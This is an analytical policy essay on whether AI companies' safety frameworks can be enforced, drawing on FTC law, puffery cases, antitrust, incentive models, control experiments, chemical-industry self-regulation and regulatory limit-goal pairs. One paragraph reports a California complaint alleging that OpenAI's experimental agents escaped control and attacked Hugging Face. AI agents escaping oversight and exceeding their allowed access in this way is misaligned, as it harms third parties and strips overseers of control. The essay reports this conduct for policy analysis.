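A company that has no duty to follow a policy may still break the law by misleading people about it. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

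The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were also often voluntary. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook accepted an order to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. An AI company that broke a safety promise might face an order first and a large fine only if it did so again.

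The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News (2026) reported in October in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a particular promise.

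California went further on November 16, 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. His office also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

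These are allegations, and OpenAI has disputed part of the broader account, saying in August that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. It also said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, complaining that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

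The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, not Senate Bill 53. The likely reasons are that the newer law fits the attack badly and the older laws offer better remedies. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation is much smaller than the $1 million available under Senate Bill 53, but California courts have counted violations by the number of people misled, which can produce a very large total. The state is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, whereas Senate Bill 53's only remedy for breaking a framework is a penalty.

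Private groups have tried the Unfair Competition Law too. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They will probably struggle to get such an order, because since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Their suit also depends less on broken promises than California's does, since it cites warnings that AI is dangerous rather than false assurances that it is safe.

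Specific claims about products can lead to similar lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, and four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

### Puffery and precise promises

Companies accused of deception often argue that nobody should have believed their claims. Courts have repeatedly accepted this argument, called the puffery defense, for corporate codes of ethics.

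The health insurer Cigna had a code of ethics that stressed integrity and compliance with the law. Federal regulators later stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. Investors sued, and in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) a federal appeals court in New York called the code's statements a textbook example of puffery. The court found them too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on, even though Cigna had plainly fallen short of them.

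The court compared them with statements by JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. In an earlier case, the same court had let investors sue JinkoSolar because it had described its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock waste monitoring teams without disclosing that serious pollution was continuing. JinkoSolar might have faced less legal risk if it had written only that it cared about the environment.

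Much the same would apply to the two invented sentences. An investor could hardly sue a company for failing to lead the industry, because no one can say what leading would have involved. But if the company announced that it had published its test results on the day of release, and it had not, anyone could prove the statement false.

But courts can still treat a precise rule as puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its Standards of Business Conduct. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court in California rejected the claim, calling a code of conduct "inherently aspirational". Such a code tells people how to behave but doesn't assure investors that everyone follows it. The court worried that any corporate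 misconduct could otherwise become securities fraud.

Lawyers would find this use of "aspirational" odd, since it covers rules that an employer can fire people for breaking. The important distinction in securities law is between a rule, such as "our staff must test every model," and a factual claim, such as "we tested this model." A system card therefore exposes an AI company to more risk under securities law than a framework does, because the card reports what the company did, while the framework mostly sets out what it should do. Senate Bill 53 makes the framework itself enforceable, so the company can be liable for breaking a rule in it even if it never claimed to have followed that rule.

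A company that breaks a safety promise has not necessarily lied, because it may have meant to keep it. Investors would usually have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or already knew it couldn't. Congress has also given public companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not for those in an initial public offering. Phrases such as "we expect to" and "moderate confidence" help protect the company, and they also tell readers how far to rely on the statement.

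These rules became more relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public. It has since said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so investors as well as safety researchers may now have reason to check that claim. Companies could respond to the risk of liability by making their statements vaguer, and Senate Bill 53 creates the same incentive.

### Antitrust limits on a shared minimum

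A careful company can lose business to a less careful one, and none of these laws fully solves that problem. A common minimum would solve it, but companies that agree on one among themselves may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to hold back products is the kind of agreement that attracts antitrust scrutiny.

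A good motive does not excuse an agreement among competitors to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule against competitive bidding, which it defended by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this justification in 1978. It reasoned that if competition was bad for safety in some industry, only Congress could make an exception, not the competitors themselves.

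An agreement not to release dangerous AI models differs in some ways from the engineers' rule, which suppressed price competition directly and had a speculative safety benefit. A shared testing requirement would address the danger itself and might leave companies free to compete on price and quality. Courts often judge technical standards by weighing their effects on competition, and many standards survive because they help customers compare or trust products. An agreement would carry more legal risk the more it limited what companies could build or when they could sell it.

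Who writes the standard also matters. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust liability. If the largest AI companies agreed on security requirements that only they could afford, a smaller rival might make a similar complaint.

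Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by publishing their methods and letting each competitor decide whether to adopt them. Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do seem to fit this approach. A public promise to match rivals' protections is not an agreement if each company decides for itself, but private talks about who will delay which model could turn it into one.

Companies may also ask the government to set the minimum. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, and a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in September 2026 for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a treaty with China to slow AI development. Senate Bill 53 avoids the antitrust problem because the state imposes the duty. But each company still writes its own framework, so two competitors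 can both obey the law with very different minimums.

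## How separate tiers affect credibility and effort

A company that writes its own safety framework decides what to promise and, later, whether to keep each promise. Stronger enforcement makes the company more likely to keep a promise, but it can also make the company less willing to promise anything.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company an amount c. If the company broke it, outsiders would find out with probability p, and the company would then pay a fine F and suffer damage to its reputation worth R. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise when

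p × (F + R) > c

The figures in this example are invented, except for the $1 million fine, which is California's maximum for one violation. A company has promised to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Testing its latest model would delay the release by a month and cost $20 million. If the public learned the company had skipped the tests, the company would lose customers and recruits worth $30 million.

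| Wording of the promise | Chance that outsiders can show a breach | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We aim to test our models thoroughly" | 5% | $1.55 million | Skip the tests |
| "We will test every model before release" | 50% | $15.5 million | Skip the tests |
| The same, plus "and publish the results on the day of release" | 90% | $27.9 million | Run the tests |

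Most of the difference in expected loss comes from detection. Doubling the fine would add less than $1 million in any row, while the promise to publish adds more than $12 million. Calling the first sentence a "commitment" would add nothing, because critics would still struggle to show a breach.

The model leaves out the staff who want to run the tests anyway, and they can matter a great deal. It also assumes a fixed cost of keeping a promise, though that cost can rise suddenly. If a rival were about to release a similar AI system and a month's delay would cost $100 million, the company would save money by skipping the tests under all three wordings.

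The company could also delete the promise before the tests are due. If the bad publicity would cost $10 million, deleting even the clearest version of the promise would cost less than keeping or breaking it. California's law requires companies to explain such changes but doesn't forbid them, so a minimum that a company writes for itself holds only as long as the company is unwilling to be seen removing it.

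### Promising less

The company has to consider these costs when it drafts the promise. Suppose the promise would earn the company $12 million in goodwill. Keeping the promise has an 80% chance of costing $5 million and a 20% chance of costing $60 million. Outsiders would detect 90% of breaches.

With a $1 million fine, a breach costs $27.9 million on average. The company would therefore keep the promise if keeping it turned out to be cheap, and break it otherwise. The company makes the promise because it costs about $9.6 million on average, which is less than the goodwill is worth.

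If the state raises the fine to $50 million, a breach costs $72 million on average, so the company would keep the promise even in the expensive case. But the average cost of the promise rises to $16 million, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company never makes the promise.

This result depends on the goodwill staying at $12 million. Customers and regulators should value a promise more if the company is sure to keep it, and if that raised the goodwill above $16 million, the company would still make the promise. Enforcement therefore discourages promises mainly when they can't tell a reliable promise from an unreliable one, or don't care.

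Lyon and Maxwell (2011) reached a similar result in *Greenwash* with a more elaborate model of environmental disclosure. In their model, activists can audit companies and penalize those that publish good news about their environmental record but hide the bad. More pressure from activists deters this behavior but also leads some companies to disclose less.

There is little direct evidence about AI companies. OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the document it wrote for regulators, as the model would predict, but it may have had other reasons. Lawyers are a clearer example. In 1979, they opposed mandatory unpaid work that many willingly endorsed as an ideal.

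A legislature can set the minimum itself. If every large developer has to test for biological weapons and publish the results, no company can escape the duty by leaving it out of its framework, and a higher fine makes compliance more likely without giving companies a reason to promise less. But legislators know less about the models than the companies do, and they can't correct a bad rule as quickly.

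With separate tiers, a company that is no longer willing to promise something can list it as a goal instead of deleting it, so outsiders at least know what the company is trying to do. But separate tiers also make it easier for the company to downgrade a promise it could have kept to a goal.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks binding promises can make a company less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He wants to limit that pain because he expects burdensome requirements that achieve little to provoke a backlash against safety work in general, not because he values profits for their own sake.

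Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He wanted them to act as "forcing functions" that make a company work urgently on safety. He says this never required ironclad commitments, only that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set itself.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, which its ASL-3 standard required for questions about chemical and biological weapons. He says researchers gave priority to a new kind of filter largely because of this requirement. Deploying the filters then took work from many departments. Engineers had to build them into the company's systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure that partners offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other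 work, and some disagreed about what was dangerous.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong defenses without something very much like its policy, though he isn't sure the defenses were worth the effort. His view of the policy's effect is one insider's judgment about what would otherwise have happened, and Anthropic also left its filters off for some contractors for eleven months. But he was arguing for a less binding policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the old one achieved.

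The requirement also led Anthropic to publish a report on its safeguards. Having to explain a change can discourage it, even when the change is allowed. When staff later proposed loosening the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

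Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even technically skilled employees who had permission to access the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and he suspects Anthropic could have met this easier version without the data limits. A clearer definition would have prevented some confusion, so this example supports better drafting as much as fewer commitments.

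The next security standards were even harder to meet. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have it ready in time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted the use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

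Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when staff faced such a daunting requirement. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, which he would run faster if he aimed for a personal record than if he aimed for a world record.

The requirement also affected how Anthropic assessed risk. Williams and Freund noted that the old thresholds gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed one. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions because of it.

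He also warns that people who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. This is plausible, but he describes it as a general risk and doesn't report a clear case at Anthropic.

Karnofsky concludes that goals should be ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly endorsed a goal. He also thinks the prospect of embarrassing the company, annoying its leaders and getting worse performance reviews will still motivate people. He admits he can't be confident of this.

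His examples support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The firm requirement for jailbreak defenses worked, and Anthropic turned out to be able to meet it. The security standards failed because they were unclear or out of reach. Together, these examples suggest that a company should promise what it can achieve and list the rest as goals, much as the bar's 1969 drafters set the punishable minimum below good practice. The examples don't show that Anthropic would have built the same defenses if it had called them a goal from the start.

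### Promises that hurt

Karnofsky's critics think he wants to remove commitments where they are most useful. If testing a model is cheap and good for business, a company will do it with or without a promise. The promise matters when a rival is catching up and the company would rather skip the tests, so a policy that becomes flexible whenever compliance would hurt its business adds very little.

Soft goals also leave more room for motivated reasoning. A company that wants to drop a goal can almost always find another project that seems a better use of its staff. Karnofsky calls this concern "fair as far as it goes" and concedes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He hopes outsiders will pressure companies by comparing their actual risk reports and plans, but he expects this pressure to depend on how worried people are about AI.

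Rigid thresholds also invite motivated reasoning, as his own account of Anthropic shows. But an outside reviewer can repeat a test of a model's abilities or question how the company interpreted the results. It is much harder to show that a company was wrong to prefer one security project to another. This favors firm commitments, provided reviewers have access to the evidence.

The rewrite also damaged trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, as writing that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. These reactions show how some attentive readers felt, but not how customers, regulators or most employees did.

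Karnofsky replies that it was better to change the policy early and on principle than to wait until the last moment. If Anthropic had relied on its escape clause once the old requirements became inconvenient, other companies might have learned that they could drop such promises without alarming anyone. He also doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, and if he is right, admitting this does little harm.

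Separating the tiers could still make a company's remaining promises more believable. Suppose a company's framework has ten minimums and ten goals, and the company has a 95% chance of keeping each minimum and a 50% chance of achieving each goal. Readers who can't tell them apart should give any one commitment a 72.5% chance of being met. Once the company labels them correctly, readers can rely on the minimums and give each goal a 50% chance.

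These numbers are also invented. The benefit depends on readers trusting the labels. If a company has just moved its most important promise into the other tier, readers may reasonably wonder which promise will move next. A new company that separates its minimums from its goals at the start would not have this problem.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Stating a minimum may also lead people who would have done more to stop there. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), which paired students as "principals" and "agents". Each agent started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who started with none and received two points for every point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum contribution or leave the agent free. Agents said in advance what they would give in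 each case.

A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so imposing one should always have helped the principal. The actual averages were quite different:

| Minimum available to the principal | Average contribution when free | Average contribution under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

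The lowest minimum did the most harm, cutting the average contribution by half. It barely constrained the selfish agents but discouraged the generous ones. The highest minimum also discouraged generous agents, but it forced the selfish ones to give enough to make up most of the difference. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. If AI companies behaved in the same way, the riskiest minimum would be one set far below what careful companies already do.

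*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) later repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants, and found weaker effects. Control still put some people off, but usually not enough to seriously undermine its benefits. In a further version, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the harm clearly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control more when they imagine it than when their own money is at stake, which is a reason to be cautious when a company predicts that regulation will destroy its goodwill.

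Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, by Landry, Lange and colleagues, found little support for such a cost in data from nearly 3,000 households. But in another study, researchers hired 693 online workers to extract information from pictures, and limiting how many they could skip reduced output by 5.5% overall, by 8.7% among the workers who had earlier put in the most time, and by 20.5% on the hardest pictures. The researchers deliberately chose a control that lazy workers could evade by entering false information, so the experiment measured the harm from control with almost none of its benefits.

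It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. Although a company can't feel distrusted, its employees can, and safety researchers who chose their jobs out of conviction may resent a checklist. But the agents in these experiments were responding to a minimum that someone else had imposed, whereas no one is signaling distrust to an AI company that writes its own.

A law imposes a minimum from outside, but companies may accept it more readily than a demand aimed at a single company. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of control*, found that control did less harm when it wasn't aimed only at one person, or when it protected something the person imposing it already had. A safety law fits both conditions fairly well, because it covers every large developer and protects what the public already has.

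Companies could also stop at the minimum simply because managers have limited budgets and tend to fund what someone will check. In a field experiment on a job with several parts, monitoring improved work on the part the employer checked and worsened work on the part it didn't. This can happen without anyone feeling insulted, so it probably applies to companies better than resentment does.

### A code without sanctions

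The chemical industry provides evidence about companies themselves. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association responded by creating Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt.

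*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a program that looked stricter than it was. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed their own companies' annual assessments, and no outsider had to check them. The industry association that ran the program could expel a member that persistently ignored it, but had never done so.

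King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using a public register of the toxic emissions that American factories above a certain size must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

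At the start, members polluted more than comparable companies, though they may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the program brought no visible benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

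Economists later reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After trying to account for the kinds of companies that chose to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants.

King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can work as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders identify the worst. When all of them can point to the same code, outsiders struggle to tell a heavy polluter from a careful company. AI safety frameworks could have a similar effect if readers treat having one as proof that a company is careful.

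The chemical industry eventually strengthened the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered the criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to get third-party certification.

Researchers have found little sign that third-party certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and finds no statistically significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small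 improvement, and a small drop in serious accidents would be hard to detect because they are rare.

One plausible explanation is that an auditor can check only what the standard requires. If the standard requires a company to have a system for reducing waste, an auditor can certify the system even if the company pollutes as much as before. The annual outside review in Anthropic's policy has the same limit because it covers procedures, not outcomes.

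The American nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. King and Lenox cite research crediting its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute supervised fewer companies, which competed less with each other, and a government regulator backed it. Twice it gave the regulator its own assessment of a company, and in one of these cases the regulator then ordered a shutdown.

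King and Lenox conclude that industry codes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or the press. For AI, the difficult part is getting outsiders the information. King and Lenox could study chemical companies because the law required factories to report their emissions in a standard form, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable register of how dangerous models are or how well companies protect them.

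### What remains to be tested

The chemical studies are the strongest evidence that a mandatory but unenforced code doesn't improve companies' performance, though they cover a single industry. The laboratory studies show that a minimum can reduce voluntary effort, but the effect is often small and may not apply to companies. The evidence that a firm commitment increased safety work at an AI company comes mainly from Karnofsky.

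Nobody has shown that separating minimums from goals makes an AI company more credible, or that legal enforcement leads it to promise less. Both are reasonable predictions. The prediction about enforcement might become testable because California's duty to follow a framework applies only to developers above the state's revenue threshold. Researchers could compare how companies above and below the threshold revise their promises, although there may be too few companies for a firm answer.

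## What a workable separation requires

Regulators in some older fields, such as American drinking water and British nuclear safety, set a legal limit and a much stricter goal for the same hazard. In these two fields both the limit and the goal are numbers, so nobody should confuse them.

### A limit and a goal for the same hazard

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets two numbers for many contaminants in drinking water. The maximum contaminant level goal is an unenforceable target, set at the level below which a contaminant poses no known or expected health risk, with a margin of safety. The maximum contaminant level is the highest level the law allows. For arsenic, which may cause cancer, the agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* lists a goal of zero and a limit of 0.010 milligrams per liter.

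Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses similar pairs of numbers in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). The higher number is the Basic Safety Level, which a new facility should at least meet. The lower is the Basic Safety Objective, a benchmark for modern standards. Most Basic Safety Levels only guide inspectors, but two are also legal limits, which ONR marks "LL". One of the two caps the annual radiation dose that a person outside a site can receive from it.

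| | Arsenic in American drinking water | Radiation dose to a person outside a British nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 0.010 milligrams per liter | 1 millisievert a year |
| Goal | Zero | 0.02 millisieverts a year |
| Who sets the limit | EPA | The government, in regulations |
| Who sets the goal | EPA | ONR |
| What links them | EPA must set the limit as close to the goal as is feasible | The operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |

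EPA first sets the goal based only on health. If a chemical may cause cancer and has no known safe dose, the goal is zero, even if no water system could achieve that. EPA then sets the limit as close to the goal as systems can get with the best available technology, taking cost into account. It can relax the limit if the benefits wouldn't justify the costs. For some contaminants, such as nitrate, the limit and the goal are the same.

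This link binds only EPA. A water company whose water contains 0.008 milligrams of arsenic per liter has met the standard and doesn't have to get closer to zero. But EPA must review every standard at least every six years, and any revision must maintain or improve the protection of health. Better treatment technology can therefore bring the limit closer to the goal.

In Britain, the link is the operator's duty to adopt any safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a site might expose its nearest neighbor to 0.2 millisieverts a year, well under the limit but ten times the objective. The operator would probably have to install shielding that halved the dose for £100,000, but probably not if it cost £500 million. Once a site meets the objective, inspectors needn't ask for more, but the operator must still make any reasonably practicable improvement.

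ONR calls this a goal-based duty, as opposed to a prescriptive one such as a fixed dose limit. It is enforceable, but what it requires depends on the case, much like the promise of "appropriate safeguards" in Amazon's framework. But a British operator has to justify its choices to an inspector who can challenge them, while Amazon decides for itself what is appropriate.

### Eight requirements

These regimes and the failures of the bar's 1969 code suggest eight requirements for an AI company that wants to separate its minimums from its goals.

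Each tier needs its own verb. The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) uses "must" for principles that closely reflect legal obligations and typically uses "should" for the rest. An AI company could write "we must" for its minimums, "we aim to" for its goals and "developers should" for its advice to the industry. It should avoid "will", which readers can take as either a promise or a prediction.

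A minimum has to be complete without the goals. A laboratory can check water against the arsenic limit without knowing that the goal is zero, because the limit doesn't refer to the goal, although EPA used the goal to choose it. By contrast, tribunals could use the aspirational provisions of the 1969 code to interpret the mandatory ones. Anthropic's plans for automated research also depend on goals, taking most of their content from those in its Roadmap.

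A minimum also needs a measurable trigger, so that people can tell when it applies. Dates and the amount of computing used in training are fairly easy to check, but "severe risk" isn't. Sometimes nobody can measure the danger itself. When the EPA has this problem with a contaminant, it requires water systems to follow a procedure or reach a level of performance, called a treatment technique. For example, it sets no limit for the parasite *Giardia*, but systems that use surface water must remove or inactivate 99.9% of it. Similarly, an AI company can't measure how likely a foreign intelligence service is to steal its models, but it can promise particular security controls.

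A precise target gives people a reason to adjust their calculations to meet it. ONR warns inspectors about arguments over small refinements, because moving an estimate to the other side of a target "does not make an unsafe situation safe". It tells them to take a pessimistic view when a facility only just meets a target. When an AI company does its own calculations, no inspector reviews them with this caution.

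Someone outside the company has to be able to find a breach of an enforceable minimum. Anthropic's criteria for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are a reasonable start. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says no well-established organizations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them.

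The company should state in advance what will happen after a breach. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do. The consequence could be just a public notice, or it could be a ban on new releases until the company fixes the problem. If the company chooses the consequence after the breach, it will probably do so under the same commercial pressure that led to the breach.

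Minimums should be harder to weaken than goals. A published explanation would be enough for a change to a goal, but weakening a minimum should require 90 days' notice, so that employees and regulators can object before the change applies. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A notice period would work better for AI than EPA's rule that a revision can never reduce protection, because some of today's safeguards will turn out to be useless, and a company that could never drop a rule would write fewer of them.

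The company should report publicly on its goals, and the duty to report should itself be a minimum. Maryland, for example, requires lawyers to report their pro bono hours, even though the hours themselves are voluntary. Anthropic's policy also requires its Risk Reports to discuss any Roadmap goals the company failed to meet.

A workable separation should also include a procedure for turning a goal into a minimum. EPA must periodically list contaminants that it doesn't yet regulate and, after asking for public comment, decide whether to regulate at least five of them. It can decide not to regulate a contaminant, but it can't put off the decision forever. An AI company could review its goals in the same way each year. Without such a procedure, a goal could remain optional long after everyone was meeting it, or a court could start enforcing it without warning, as Iowa's did with John Behnke.

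### One commitment, redrafted

Anthropic already divides its statements on model weight security into tiers, in which RAND's Level 4, the standard for stopping state-level attackers, is only a recommendation. The table below illustrates how a company could write similar tiers to meet the eight requirements. Its text and dates are invented.

| Tier | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Minimum | "By June 30, 2027, we must have a system that stops anyone from copying the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless two authorized employees approve. By the same date, and every six months afterwards, we must have an outside auditor test the system and publish whether it passed. If we miss a date or fail a test, we must not release a new model until we pass." |
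| Minimum, on procedure | "Every six months, we must publish our progress towards each goal. Within 90 days of reaching a goal, our board must either make it a minimum or publish its reasons for not doing so. We must give 90 days' public notice before weakening any minimum." |
| Company goal | "We aim to reach Level 4 security by December 31, 2028." |
| Industry recommendation | "Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations should reach Level 4 security by December 31, 2028, and governments should require it." |

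Suppose the company finishes its approval system late, and the auditor can't test it until July 20, 2027. Even if the system passes, the company has broken its promise by missing the deadline by 20 days, and it can't release a new model during those 20 days. If the text is in a framework covered by California's law, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty. Managers who saw the delay coming in early June couldn't have removed the deadline in time, because that would have required 90 days' notice.

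If the company reaches the end of 2028 without Level 4 security, it has missed a goal but hasn't breached a minimum. It has to disclose this in its next progress report, and readers can decide how much to trust its other goals. If it doesn't publish the report, it breaches a minimum.

The company owes nothing when the recommendation's deadline passes, no matter how many developers have fallen short. But legislators could quote the recommendation if the company later opposed a law requiring Level 4.

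The minimum in this example is easy to check but narrow. An attacker might exploit a software flaw to copy the weights without anyone's approval, so the company could pass every test and still have them stolen. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about Anthropic's old security standard. Adding more controls to the minimum would help, but no list will cover every attack, which is a good reason to keep the broader goal beside it.

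A company could stay below the trigger by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations, or by finding a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computing. The company would therefore have to review the threshold regularly, and the waiting period would make it harder to raise the threshold just before a large training run.

### Board approval and minimum staffing

Williams and Freund suggest two extra minimums for Anthropic: board approval of its more capable models, and minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. They consider both relatively small burdens.

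Board approval is easy to check, because an auditor can compare the date of the vote with the date of the release. The trigger for a vote is harder to check. If the board has to vote only on models above a capability threshold, managers who want to avoid a vote have a reason to judge a model below it. Requiring a vote on every new frontier model would remove that incentive. A board could still approve everything, but its members would find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about the risks.

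A minimum number of safety staff could link an enforceable minimum to a goal, somewhat like the British duty to keep reducing risk. The company would promise a certain amount of effort without promising success. But it could meet a staffing target by moving people to a team with "safety" in its name, so the rule would have to define who counts. A minimum amount of computing power for safety research might be easier to audit. Neither minimum should be far below what the company already provides, since experiments suggest that low minimums discourage voluntary effort most.

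### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a far more ambitious minimum, which would limit how capable AI systems can become. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers adopt common limits. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

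Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers often use its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the company's models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76.

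This would give developers a numerical trigger, which most safety frameworks lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

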